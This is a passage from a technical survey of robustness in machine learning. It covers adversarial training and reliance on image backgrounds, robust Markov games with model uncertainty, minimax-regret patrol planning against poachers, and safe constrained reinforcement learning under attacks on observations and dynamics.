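On ImageNet-9, the ResNet50 trained against attacks with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9 per cent of its accuracy when the backgrounds came from random classes, compared with 9.7 per cent for the ordinary ResNet50. This is an extreme case, and few people would choose that network for an agent, because its accuracy on ImageNet was only 56.1 per cent, against 75.8 per cent for the ordinary one. With the smallest ℓ2 budget, ImageNet accuracy was 74.1 per cent. The losses on ImageNet-9 grew almost steadily with the budget, which makes it more likely that the training against attacks caused them.

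Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to either the object or its surroundings and compared the loss of accuracy. ℓ2 training made networks relatively less sensitive to the object on both datasets they used. ℓ∞ training did so on RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, but not on Salient ImageNet-1M, which has a thousand. They suggest this is because making one class's background look like another's takes a large change when there are ten very different classes, but may take only a small change when there are a thousand. This is plausible, but they did not directly measure how large a change is needed.

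They then reversed the experiment and added a spurious feature, tinting most pictures from five classes red and most from the other five green. They trained ordinary networks on these pictures. The more reliable the tint, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test pictures had the same tints. Accuracy rose up to four times as much under attack as it did without an attack. The tint raised one colour by a quarter of its full range, or about 64 brightness levels, so it could not be hidden by an attacker limited to 8 levels per pixel, the largest ℓ∞ budget among the ImageNet networks. Relying on such a cue can therefore help an agent under attack in familiar surroundings.

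In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained networks to resist attacks on several kinds of images and found that the resistance carried over to a kind the networks had not seen. This need not contradict the result of Moayeri and colleagues, who asked whether protection against attacks makes a shift more harmful, not whether the protection survives it. A network could keep its resistance to attacks in new surroundings and still make more mistakes there when nobody attacks it.

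### When attacks reduce reliance on the background

On ImageNet-9, half of the networks trained with an ℓ∞ limit had no larger gap than ordinary ones, and Moayeri and colleagues found that this training sometimes seemed to reduce reliance on spurious features. Their linear model can't explain a reduction, because ordinary training in that model already gives the background a weight of 0. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) therefore studies data on which an ordinary classifier does use the spurious feature.

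In their data, the label is +1 or −1. The core feature is centred on +μ₁ or −μ₁ and always matches the label. The spurious feature is centred on +μ₂ or −μ₂ and matches the label in a share ζ of the training examples. A feature is more separable if its two centres are further apart compared with the spread around them. Adversarial training normally recalculates the attack after every update, which makes it hard to analyse, so they replace it with two stages:

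1. Train a linear classifier on the original data.
2. Shift every training example by a small amount in the direction that does this classifier most harm, and train a second classifier on the shifted examples.

They then compare both classifiers on unshifted test data in which the spurious feature matches the label only half the time. The centres range from 0.5 to 3, the variance is 1, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.01.

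If the spurious feature is more separable than the core feature and nearly always matches the label, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ shifts can reduce accuracy on the balanced test data. ℓ∞ shifts can improve accuracy when the data is moderately biased, over a wide range of separabilities, or when the data is heavily biased but the core feature is more separable. Experiments with artificial data gave similar results, both with the two stages and with a new attack at every training step.

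We can see why by fitting both classifiers with least squares. The strength of a feature's link to the label is then the feature's average value after we reverse its sign in every example labelled −1. For the core feature, this is μ₁. For the background, it is (2ζ − 1)μ₂, because mismatched examples cancel some of the matched ones. An ℓ∞ shift subtracts the same amount from both links, which weakens the smaller one proportionally more. The table shows the background's link divided by the core feature's link, with a budget of 0.1 to make the effect visible. Following Wang and colleagues, we make the ℓ2 budget √2 times as large.

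| Background matches label | μ₁ (core) | μ₂ | Before the shift | After an ℓ∞ shift | After an ℓ2 shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 95% | 1 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The classifier's relative weight on the background rises and falls with this ratio. In this calculation, ℓ∞ shifts reduce reliance on the background whenever (2ζ − 1)μ₂ is smaller than μ₁, while ℓ2 shifts increase it in all three cases. ℓ2 shifts move each feature in proportion to its weight, and least squares already gives the background less weight relative to the strength of its link to the label, because the mismatched examples make the background less consistent.

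The two papers are more consistent than their headline results suggest. With the variance fixed, moving a feature's centres further apart also increases the change an attacker needs to fake it. In both papers, ℓ∞ training can favour the background when it is harder to fake than the core feature, and Wang and colleagues add that the background must also match the label often enough. The two kinds of robustness therefore conflict only when the background predicts the label in training but stops doing so in use, and the attack limit makes the background worth relying on. ℓ2 limits make it worth relying on much more readily than ℓ∞ limits.

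The evidence is strongest for ℓ2 training, where the theory and the tests on real networks agree. Moayeri and colleagues also found the effect in six other network designs. The conditions for ℓ∞ training are less certain, because Wang and colleagues tested them only on artificial data with linear classifiers, and a budget of 0.01 shows the direction of the effect better than its size. Wang and colleagues consider separability hard to measure in real images. Wang and Wang (2024), whose *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation* is the source of the data model, were more hopeful that researchers could assess it. Measuring separability for the backgrounds in ImageNet-9 would show whether it predicts which ℓ∞-trained networks rely more on those backgrounds.

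### Breaking the link in the training data

A designer can also remove the link between background and label before training. Roder and Schweighofer train a small network to find the bird in each picture, fill in the hole it leaves, and paste the birds onto one another's backgrounds. They had to mark the bird's rough position in only 287 pictures. When the original training data had no birds on mismatched backgrounds, the method raised accuracy in the worst group from 33.4 to about 92 per cent.

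For the robot arm, Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both camera positions. Success in the mismatched trials rose from 20 to 75 per cent. But variety alone is not enough. In a simulation, they increased the camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position, and success in mismatched trials fell to zero. Standard ways of varying images can also make results worse. When Roder and Schweighofer blended training pictures and changed their colours, accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group fell from 33.4 to 15.9 per cent.

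In the two-feature example, setting the correlation to 0 removes the conflict under all three attack limits, because a weight on the background then adds error without reducing the attacker's push. This suggests swapping the backgrounds first and then training against attacks. Roder and Schweighofer measured accuracy only on unattacked pictures, so the combination still needs to be tested.

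## Planning against an opponent when the model may be wrong

Swapping the backgrounds and then training against attacks would address the two problems one at a time, but in the bridge example, a designer who analysed the two threats separately missed the best policy. An agent that plans ahead can account for both threats in one calculation if its designer can specify what the opponent can do and how wrong the model may be. The main way to do this is with a robust Markov game, in which the agent faces a strategic opponent and the transition probabilities can be any in an uncertainty set.

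### One matrix game per state

Erim Kardeş proposed the model in 2005. In 2011 Kardeş, Fernando Ordóñez and Randolph Hall published a version with discounted rewards and applied it to queue control. Machine-learning researchers later took up the model. In the July 2026 revision of their paper, Lu and colleagues consider an agent that has to learn the game while playing it.

In their version, each round has H steps, and each step gives the agent a reward between 0 and 1, which the opponent tries to keep low. The agent follows a policy π and the opponent a policy ν. Both see the current state, and they move at the same time. From state s at step h, the value of the two policies is

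V_h^{π,ν}(s) = min over P in 𝒫 of E( r_h + r_{h+1} + … + r_H )

The value includes a minimum over world models, so policies are compared by how each performs under its own worst-case transitions. Rectangularity here means that nature can choose transitions separately for each state and each pair of moves a, b.

The planner works backwards from the end of the round:

1. Give every state a value of 0 after the last step.
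2. For each state and each pair of moves, add the immediate reward to the lowest expected value of the next state that the uncertainty set allows.
3. Put the results for each state in a table, with a row for each of the agent's moves and a column for each of the opponent's.
4. Solve each table as a one-step zero-sum game in which both players may choose at random. The value of this game is the value of the state.
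5. Go back one step and repeat.

In symbols, steps 2 and 4 are

Q_h(s, a, b) = r_h(s, a, b) + min over p in 𝒫(s, a, b) of Σ p(s′) V_{h+1}(s′)

V_h(s) = val Q_h(s, ·, ·)

where "val" has the same meaning as in Shapley's formula. Each table takes one linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. If the opponent has only one possible move, the procedure solves a robust Markov decision process. If the uncertainty set contains only the nominal model, it solves Shapley's game with a fixed number of steps.

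Lu and colleagues prove that this procedure yields an equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own, even though nature picks the worst transitions for each pair. They also prove that, as in Shapley's game, the agent can guarantee the same value whether it commits to its policy before or after the opponent.

### Two roads and an attacker

In this invented one-step example, a vehicle takes either the northern or the southern road, and an attacker waits beside one of them. The table gives the vehicle's chance of arriving safely under the nominal model.

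| Vehicle's road | Attacker waits in the south | Attacker waits in the north |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| South | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If the vehicle takes the northern road with probability x, it arrives safely with probability 0.5 + 0.4x when the attacker is in the south and 0.8 − 0.4x when the attacker is in the north. The two probabilities are equal at x = 0.375, so in the ordinary equilibrium the vehicle takes the northern road on 37.5 per cent of trips, which guarantees a 0.65 chance of arriving safely.

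Now suppose the designer has few records of attacks in the south, so both chances in the first column may be up to 0.2 lower. With the full reduction, the first expression becomes 0.3 + 0.4x, and the two expressions are equal at x = 0.625.

| Trips on the northern road | Guarantee if the model is right | Guarantee if the first column may be 0.2 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 62.5% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

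The robust mix uses the northern road more because that road is safer when the attacker is in the south, where the model may be wrong. A designer who solved the ordinary game first and then subtracted a safety margin would have kept the first mix, which guarantees 0.45. If the model turns out to be right and the attacker plays well, the robust mix does 0.1 worse than the first mix.

Lu and colleagues use one radius for every state and every pair of moves. The example varies the radius by the attacker's move, but the recursion works the same way. With a common radius of 0.2, all four chances would fall by 0.2, so the guarantee would be 0.45 and the best mix would still be 37.5 per cent. In a longer game, a common radius can change the mix, because moving the same amount of probability from the best next state to the worst does more harm where their values differ more.

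Lu and colleagues explain why nature and the attacker should not be merged into one player in order to use Shapley's game, even though both act against the vehicle. As in the cart example, nature's choice can depend on the agent's move, but the attacker must choose without knowing that move. A merged player with nature's information would also know where to wait. The northern road would then be worth 0.4 and the southern road 0.3, and the guarantee would fall from 0.55 to 0.4.

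### Learning the game by playing it

The recursion requires the nominal transition probabilities. An agent that doesn't know them has to estimate them from practice in the training environment, where nature's worst case doesn't occur.

The usual measure of the cost of learning is regret, the total shortfall over K rounds of practice:

regret = Σ_k ( V\*(s₁) − V^{π_k,ν_k}(s₁) )

Here V\*(s₁) is the equilibrium value from the starting state, and π_k and ν_k are the two players' policies in round k. Both terms assume the worst transitions in the set. The benchmark is only what the agent could have guaranteed against the best opponent, so an agent with no regret may still have missed easy gains against a weak opponent.

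If regret grows more slowly than K, the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. Lu and colleagues showed that this is impossible on some problems, even without an opponent. Their example has a good state, a bad state and two actions. In a version with the cart, each round has three steps, and the cart earns 1 on every step when it is moving and 0 when it is stuck. The cart never gets stuck in training. One manoeuvre would free a stuck cart with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5, but the agent doesn't know which is which.

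If nature can add a 0.1 chance of getting stuck at each step, choosing the wrong manoeuvre lowers the worst-case reward by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 per round. The agent never learns from practice which manoeuvre is better, so it can only guess. If it guesses afresh each time, its regret is about 20 after 1,000 rounds and about 20,000 after a million.

In general, for at least one of two such problems, the regret of any learning method grows at least in proportion to ρHK, where ρ is the radius of the set. Lu and colleagues call the cause support shift, meaning that the worst case leads to states that training never visits. A tiny chance of visiting them is not enough, because if the cart got stuck with probability 2^−H, the agent would need a number of rounds exponential in H. A designer who can start the simulated cart in the stuck state avoids the problem, so the difficulty comes from how the agent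 collects data and not from the robust objective alone.

The earlier exception for problems with a failure state also applies to games. Lu and colleagues assume that some state has a worst-case value of 0 whatever policies the players use. A state that gives no reward and that the agent can never leave satisfies this assumption. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be worth 10 or 4, a failure state is worth 0, and ρ is 0.2. In the worst case, 0.2 of the probability moves from the state worth 10 to failure, which gives an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 5. The agent can calculate this from the two states it sees in training, because failure adds nothing to the sum and there is nothing to learn about how to behave after it.

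Zheng and Lin (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, defend a similar assumption with the examples of soldiers who may be killed, patients who may die and computer games that a player can lose in any round. They add, correctly, that a designer can always attach an isolated failure state without changing the best policy under the nominal model. But this changes the robust problem, because nature can now send the agent to the new state, which lowers the guarantee. In the cart example, nature would make the agent fail rather than get stuck, and the choice of manoeuvre would no longer affect the guarantee. The agent would learn efficiently because the designer had removed the hard part of the learning problem.

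Under their assumption, Lu and colleagues give a learning method for the game. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting what followed each pair of moves. It then adds a bonus to the value of pairs it has rarely seen, so that the agent tries them, and solves one matrix game per state. The agent plays the resulting policy for a round and updates its counts. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

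min(H, 1/ρ) × H × S × √(A × B × K)

where S is the number of states and A and B are the numbers of moves available to the agent and the opponent. Because of the square root, practising for four times as many rounds halves the average shortfall. A larger radius makes the bound smaller. This is because the worst-case values of any two states differ by at most 1/ρ, so the agent has less to gain from telling states apart.

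The bound holds against an opponent who studies all earlier rounds before choosing a policy for the next one. Such an opponent makes the proof harder, because the policy it chooses need not be the worst one the agent planned for. With 100 states and min(H, 1/ρ) equal to 10, the bound is about 32 times as large as the one Lu and colleagues prove for a single agent, even if the opponent has only one move. The gap may reflect the method of proof more than the difficulty of the problem, since they give no matching lower bound.

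### When each player has a different worst case

So far, the worst case has meant the model errors that most hurt the agent. But an attacker may also be unsure about the world, and will then prepare for different errors. Roch and Wang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, point out that the order of the maximum and minimum can then matter, even if one player's reward is the other's loss.

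In the two-road example, suppose the chances in the first column may be up to 0.1 higher or lower. A cautious vehicle plans for the lower chances and can guarantee a 0.6 chance of safety, while a cautious attacker plans for the higher ones and can only be sure of holding the vehicle to 0.7. The two figures no longer match, so the game has no single value. Lu and colleagues avoid this gap by assuming the worst case for the agent in both calculations. That is the right choice for a guarantee, because the vehicle's 0.6 holds whatever the attacker believes, but it is less reliable for predicting what a cautious attacker will do.

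Many games also have players whose interests are only partly opposed. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, treat nature as an implicit player that works against each agent separately. They prove that an equilibrium exists if the numbers of states and moves are finite and the uncertainty sets are closed and bounded. Autonomous racing cars motivated their work because the cars often do worse in reality than in simulation.

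Small modelling errors can matter more in games than for a single agent, because each player reacts to the others. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a fisherman and an officer who tries to prevent illegal fishing. The fisherman loses the fishing licence after 100 punishments. One parameter of the environment is 0.049 in one city and 0.051 in another. The equilibrium learned in the first city ends with the loss of the licence, while the one learned in the second leads to no punishment. The robust equilibrium is the same in both cities. The case was constructed to be sensitive, but it shows why a designer can't assume that a nearly correct model will predict people's behaviour nearly correctly.

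Learning also takes more data as players join. Shi and colleagues let the learner sample any state and any combination of moves, which rules out support shift, but the data their method needs still grow with the number of combinations. Their lower bound on the data required grows only with the number of moves available to the player who has the most. With five players and ten moves each, these numbers are 100,000 and 10, so the amount of data actually required could lie anywhere in a very wide range.

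*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) narrows the range for agents that learn by playing. It confirms that support shift can make regret grow in proportion to K, and it constructs a game without support shift in which regret still grows at least as fast as the square root of K times the number of combinations. The paper explains that nature may choose a different worst case for every combination, so the agents have to estimate the whole model. In an ordinary game, each agent can judge its policy directly from the rewards it receives.

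With failure states, the regret of Farhat and colleagues' method, MORNAVI, grows with the same square root. They also analyse uncertainty sets defined by relative entropy. Such a set excludes any outcome that the nominal model rules out, so it needs no failure states. But the amount of data that guarantee requires includes a factor of exp(2H²), where H is the number of steps in the game. For three steps, this factor is about 66 million. They note that another form of the bound replaces it with a factor that depends on the smallest transition probability.

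Zheng and Lin replace the table of states and moves with d numerical features, so their bound depends on d instead of the number of state-move combinations. The bound requires further conditions on the features. Without them, the total exploration bonus can grow in proportion to K, even in a problem with three states. The bound also depends on the smallest radius that any player chooses, so one player who is willing to take risks can weaken the learning guarantee for everyone. In a simulated game with two players and five states, their method lost less reward than a non-robust one as the chance of entering the failure state rose. They designed the game to bring out this difference, so the result is a check that the method works but is weak evidence about larger problems.

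All these results concern rounds of fixed length, but a warehouse robot may run for years, and its designer may care about average reward per step, without discounting future rewards. Roch and Wang prove that a robust game with this objective may have no equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state. Their counterexample has three states and two actions, and nature can use small changes in a player's policy to trap the game in a different group of states. An equilibrium does exist if the players can always get from any state to any other under all policies and all models in the set. A robot that can permanently break down violates this condition, so the same kind of failure state that makes learning easier in short rounds can remove the guarantee of an equilibrium when play has no end.

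### Patrols against poachers

Poachers are real attackers, but few of them plan like the opponent in a Markov game. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) explains that people who poach or fish illegally attack often, spend little effort on each attack and generally don't watch the patrols for long beforehand. Their frequent attacks also leave more data than attacks on airports or trains. Researchers therefore tend to fit a model of how poachers behave instead of assuming the cleverest possible opponent.

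Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, fitted such a model to seven years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, including 138,000 positions from rangers' GPS devices. The park consists of squares one kilometre wide. In their planning model, the probability that a poacher sets a snare in square i during a given period is

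logistic( zᵢ + β × past patrols in the square + η × past patrols in neighbouring squares )

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and zᵢ measures how attractive the square is to poachers. The fitted β was negative over every period tested, so more patrols were associated with less poaching in the same square later. The fitted η was positive, which suggests that some poachers moved to neighbouring squares. With the narrowest definition of a neighbour, β was about −0.1 and η about 0.7. These are correlations, and part of the positive η could arise because rangers follow poachers into an area from month to month.

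The poacher in this set-up is therefore a formula inside the environment. Nature picks the uncertain numbers in the formula, such as each zᵢ, from a range. The ranger is the only strategic player. In each period, the ranger divides limited patrol time among the squares, aiming to have as many animals as possible alive at the end.

Xu and colleagues don't maximise the worst-case number of animals. They minimise the largest regret, which has a different meaning here from regret in learning. For a patrol plan π and parameters z, it is

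regret(π, z) = r(π\*(z), z) − r(π, z)

where r is the expected number of animals and π\*(z) is the best plan for someone who knew z. An invented example shows how the two criteria can disagree.

| Plan | Animals left, heavy poaching | Animals left, light poaching | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 5 | 100 | 5 | 15 |

A ranger who judges each plan by its worst result chooses plan A and gives up 40 animals if poaching turns out to be light. Minimising regret favours plan B, which is never more than 15 animals short of the best plan. Xu and colleagues prefer regret because it is less conservative. Using regret helps when some conditions are so bad that no plan does well, since those conditions would otherwise dominate the choice. But it doesn't limit how bad the worst result can be. If a population of 5 can't recover, plan A is the better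 choice.

Regret is also harder to compute, because finding the parameters with the largest regret requires knowing the best plan for each set of parameters considered. MIRROR, the method of Xu and colleagues, therefore trains nature's parameters together with a rival patrol plan to make the ranger's regret as large as possible. Otherwise it works much like GRAD, the method of Liang and colleagues, with patrol plans as the agents, sets of parameters as the opponents and regret as the score. In each round, it also stores plans trained on slightly altered parameters.

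Xu and colleagues prove that this process comes within any chosen margin of the smallest possible maximum regret in a finite number of rounds. The proof assumes that each training run finds a best response. Training a neural network often doesn't find one, and a plan trained for one set of parameters sometimes did worse under those parameters than a plan trained for a different set. The altered parameters are included to catch such failures.

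In a simulator based on the park data, with 25 to 100 squares, MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret in every setting. The alternatives included a plan for the middle of each range, the adversarial training of Pinto and colleagues, and a version of that training changed to target regret. MIRROR's advantage grew as the ranger planned further ahead. Planning takes 5 to 15 hours of computing a month, which is practical for rangers who plan monthly.

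This is good evidence that MIRROR optimises what its designers intended, but much weaker evidence about poaching. Xu and colleagues measured the maximum regret against the best plans that any of the methods had found, so the true figure may be higher. They also didn't compare worst-case numbers of animals. Their standard simulation set β to −5, far stronger than any fitted value, although the simulation and the fitted models may use different scales for patrol effort. The simulated poachers always followed the formula, which accounts for past patrols but not past success. In the experiments with human subjects that De Nittis and Trovò review, people who had succeeded at one target tended to choose similar ones next time, and people who had failed avoided similar ones. The formula would fit an organised gang that studied the patrol schedule even less well, and the robust Markov game would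 then be the safer model.

### Hidden moves, false readings and linked errors

The robust Markov game would also be difficult to use against poachers. The learning method of Lu and colleagues counts what follows each pair of moves by the agent and its opponent, so the agent has to see what the opponent did. Rangers remove only an estimated 10 per cent of snares, which suggests that they don't see most of the snares poachers set.

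Suppose the attacker in the two-road example waits in the north and in the south equally often during training, and the vehicle records only whether it arrived safely. It arrives safely on 65 per cent of trips by either road, so there seems to be no reason to mix them. But if the vehicle then always takes the same road, an attacker who notices can cut its chance of arriving safely to 0.4 on the northern road or 0.5 on the southern one. This problem affects learning but not planning, because an agent that already knows the table doesn't need to see the attacker's moves.

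False readings are also a problem for planning. The recursion gives the agent a separate mix of actions for each state, but an agent can't use these if it can't tell which state it is in, like the vehicle at the bridge. The game also combines all consequences into a single reward, so a fixed limit on accidents needs a separate constraint.

As with Iyengar's urn, rectangularity can make the plan too cautious when errors are linked. Suppose that, when the attacker is in the south, a single fault can lower the vehicle's chance of safety by 0.2 on either road, but not on both. The fault is already present when the vehicle picks a road. Using each road half the time then guarantees a 0.6 chance of safety. A rectangular set can't represent the link, so the planner must allow for both chances falling. It therefore chooses the northern road on 62.5 per cent of trips and guarantees only 0.55. With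 two roads, we can find the better mix by hand, but Farhat and colleagues note that robust planning without rectangularity can be NP-hard even for a single agent.

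## Keeping a safety limit under attack

With the single reward of a robust Markov game, a designer who wants few accidents has to put a price on each one. If the price is too low, the agent accepts accidents in return for speed. If it is too high, the agent may never leave the depot. A constrained Markov decision process avoids this choice by treating safety separately. Each step has a reward r and a cost c, which might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the designer sets a budget d for the expected total cost:

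max over π of V_r^π, subject to V_c^π ≤ d

V_r^π and V_c^π are the expected discounted totals of reward and cost under the policy π. The limit applies to the average cost over many trips, so if we ignore discounting, a budget of 1 permits a policy that has no collisions on nine trips out of ten and ten collisions on the tenth.

### Why the best policy has no margin

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, studied attacks that falsify such an agent's observations, within the same kind of limits as in the Atari experiments. They call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy that stays within the budget, so every tempting policy exceeds the budget.

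Liu and colleagues prove that if tempting policies exist and an agent can switch at random between policies, its best permitted policy has a cost exactly at the limit. Suppose a vehicle can drive carefully, with a reward of 6 and a cost of 0, or fast, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 4. If the limit is 1, it should drive fast on a random quarter of its trips, which gives an average reward of 7 and an average cost of 1. Any attack that raises the cost even slightly then breaks the limit.

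The attack can also raise the reward. If false readings make the vehicle drive fast on every trip, its reward rises to 10 and its cost to 4. More generally, an agent acting on false readings still follows some policy. If that policy earns more than the best permitted one, it is a tempting policy and therefore exceeds the budget. An operator who monitors only the reward would think the agent had improved.

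Liu and colleagues carry out this attack with a network that estimates future reward. At each step, they show the agent the permitted reading that leads to the highest estimate. A second attack does the same with future cost. They tested both on a simulated car that earns reward for speed and incurs a cost when it crosses a boundary or drives too fast. Without an attack, the car had a reward of 561 and a cost of 0.16. The reward-raising attack increased these to 625 and 184. An older attack by Zhang and colleagues looks for the reading that changes the agent's action probabilities most. It reduced rewards but often failed to raise costs, perhaps because an agent that performs badly stays away from dangerous places.

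The attack meant to raise the reward did so in four of the six tasks. In the other two, the reward fell from 447 to 296 and from 707 to 122, so the attack did not stay hidden. The reward probably fell because the attacker's estimate assumes that the attack stops after the current step.

Training the car on false readings from the cost attack kept its cost at 0.02 or less under both attacks, but lowered its reward to 506 when it was not under attack. In theory, a policy that stays within its budget under the strongest cost attack is safe against every attack of the same size. But a trained attacker may not find the strongest attack. After Liu and colleagues trained a circling drone in the same way, its cost was only 0.9 under the cost attack but 11 under the reward-raising attack.

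### The worst case for reward and the worst case for safety

The drone's result also shows why a designer can't rely on one opponent. The disturbance that reduces reward the most may be quite different from the one that causes the most accidents. In this invented example, an attacker can either block a vehicle's road or cut in front of it, and the budget allows a cost of 2.

| Policy | Reward if blocked | Cost if blocked | Reward if cut off | Cost if cut off |
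|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Steady | 4 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Slow | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Blocking the road reduces the reward most, and cutting in harms safety most. The fast policy can incur a cost of 3, which exceeds the budget. The steady policy stays within the budget and guarantees a reward of 4, so it is the best choice.

Suppose the designer trains one opponent to minimise r − λc, where λ is the weight on each unit of cost. With λ = 1, blocking the fast vehicle gives 5 and cutting it off gives 9 − 3 = 6, so the opponent blocks the road. The designer sees a reward of 5 and no collisions, and picks the fast policy. A training method that raises λ only when the observed cost exceeds the budget would not correct this mistake, because it would lower λ even further.

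A very high penalty causes the opposite problem. With λ = 10, the steady policy scores 8 − 20 = −12 when the attacker cuts in, so the designer picks the slow policy and gives up 1 unit of reward to avoid collisions that the budget allows. In this example, only penalties between about 1.7 and 2.5 lead to the steady policy.

### Why one price is no longer enough

In an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, the right price solves the problem. The designer looks for the policy with the highest value of

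V_r^π − λ( V_c^π − d )

and adjusts λ until this value is as low as possible. The result equals the best reward within the budget, a property that mathematicians call strong duality. Many training methods rely on it, including the one that trained Liu and colleagues' car. As Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, point out, the argument breaks down under attack, because one opponent on the weighted sum can't stand for both worst cases.

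Calculating the worst cases for reward and safety separately doesn't restore duality either. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, give a counterexample with two states and no attacker. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in state 0 and a safety score of 1 for each step in state 1, from which it always returns to state 0. In state 0, it can stay or try to leave, and each attempt to leave fails with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The worst case for reward is 0.25, because the agent then spends the most time in state 1, and the worst case for safety is 0.75.

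Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with an example that requires a safety score of 1, although no policy in it can guarantee more than 2/9. When the required score is 0.1 and the discount is 0.5, the best policy tries to leave 42 per cent of the time and guarantees a reward of 1.727. The price method gives 1.755, which no policy that depends only on the current state can guarantee while meeting the safety requirement.

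An agent with a memory can close this gap by tossing a weighted coin once, at the start, and remembering the result. If the coin lands heads, which has probability 0.45, the agent tries to leave at every opportunity. Otherwise it always stays. This guarantees a safety score of 0.45 × 2/9 = 0.1 and a reward of 0.45 × 1.455 + 0.55 × 2 = 1.755. In an ordinary constrained problem, some policy without a memory would do equally well, but here the memoryless policy that matches the coin toss for one failure probability doesn't match it for another.

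Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, also show that memory can help, but for a different reason. An agent that has already collected enough safety score can use its last step to pursue reward, but the current state may not show whether it has collected enough. They therefore include in the state the safety score the agent still needs. Once the agent has memory, it also matters whether nature can adapt. They give a policy that just meets the limit if nature fixes its probabilities in advance, but breaks it if nature can change them during the episode.

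Both 2025 papers offer methods for uncertain models without an attacker. Ma and colleagues' method does not use penalty weights to trade safety against reward. If the worst-case safety score is too low, the method changes the policy to raise it. Otherwise, it tries to raise the worst-case reward and records the best safe policy so far. On a small grid with slippery ground, it learned to take a longer, safer path, while a method that ignored the uncertainty took the shortest one. The guarantee weakens as the uncertainty grows, because the possible loss of reward and the amount by which the policy may break the safety limit both include a term proportional to the size of the uncertainty set.

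Ganguly and Ghosh's method needs roughly S × A × H⁵/ε² samples to come within ε of both targets, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and H is the number of steps. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the data needed by about 32. The agent must be able to sample any state and action in a simulator, which avoids the support shift that made learning by playing so hard. Ganguly and Ghosh measure the reward only against policies that meet the limit on every possible path. With a total-variation set, nature can send the agent to any state, so a single state where the best achievable safety score is too low can leave no such policy, and then the result guarantees nothing about reward.

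### A region that the agent can keep safe

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier answer to the attacker's problem, using two opponents and two policies. It describes a constrained zero-sum Markov game in which the agent must respect a limit at every step, not just on average. A function h(s) is at least 0 in every permitted state. For a vehicle, h could be its distance from a barrier.

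An agent must stay in states from which it can keep respecting the safety limit, even under attack. Suppose a vehicle needs 2 metres to stop before a barrier, and an attacker can add up to 1.5 metres by pouring oil on the road. The vehicle can be sure of stopping in time if it is 4 metres from the barrier, but not if it is 3 metres away, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. Li and colleagues use the term robust invariant set for the states from which some policy can respect the limit for ever, whatever the attacker does.

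To find this region, they calculate the lowest value of h that the agent will encounter if it acts as safely as possible and the opponent does its worst:

Q(s, a, b) = min( h(s), max over a′ of min over b′ of Q(s′, a′, b′) )

The agent's action is a, the attacker's is b, and s′ is the next state. Reward doesn't appear in the equation. The minimum over b′ comes after the maximum over a′, so the result holds even if the attacker sees the agent's action before choosing its own.

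The safety policy maximizes Q. The task policy maximizes reward, but inside the safe region it may use only actions that keep the vehicle there whatever the opponent does. It chooses among these actions by solving a zero-sum game for reward, much like the matrix games in the previous section. Outside the region, it copies the safety policy. The method improves the two policies in turn, and the region it has identified as safe never shrinks as the safety policy improves. Li and colleagues prove that both policies converge to the best ones if there are finitely many states and actions, and if the current state and the two actions fully determine the next state.

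DRAC, the practical version for robots, replaces the exact calculations with neural networks and trains one opponent to reduce reward and another to break the safety limit. The opponents push on the robot or disturb its controls, as in Pinto and colleagues' work. They don't falsify sensor readings. False readings would make the policy look up the permitted actions for the wrong state.

Li and colleagues tested DRAC on a cart with a pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker. Only DRAC and a simpler version trained without the reward opponent stayed within the limits under both kinds of attack. The simpler version's success against an opponent absent from its training supports the idea that the safe region protects against any opponent of the same strength. But every attack in these tests came from DRAC's own training. The attacks on KataGo show how much a new attacker, trained against the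 finished agent, might change these results.

### Learning the dynamics with an attacker present

In April 2026, Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh proposed a method called RHC-UCRL, which also bounds how much an agent loses while it learns. The next state is

s′ = f(s, a, b) + noise

and the agent doesn't know f. Each step gives a reward and a safety score, both between 0 and 1. The agent and its opponent follow policies π and ν, and J_r and J_u are the expected totals of reward and safety score over an episode. The aim is

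max over π of min over ν of J_r(π, ν), subject to min over ν of J_u(π, ν) ≥ m

where m is the required safety score. The two minima are separate, so each can have its own worst opponent. To solve the problem with one opponent, Ganguly and colleagues replace it by

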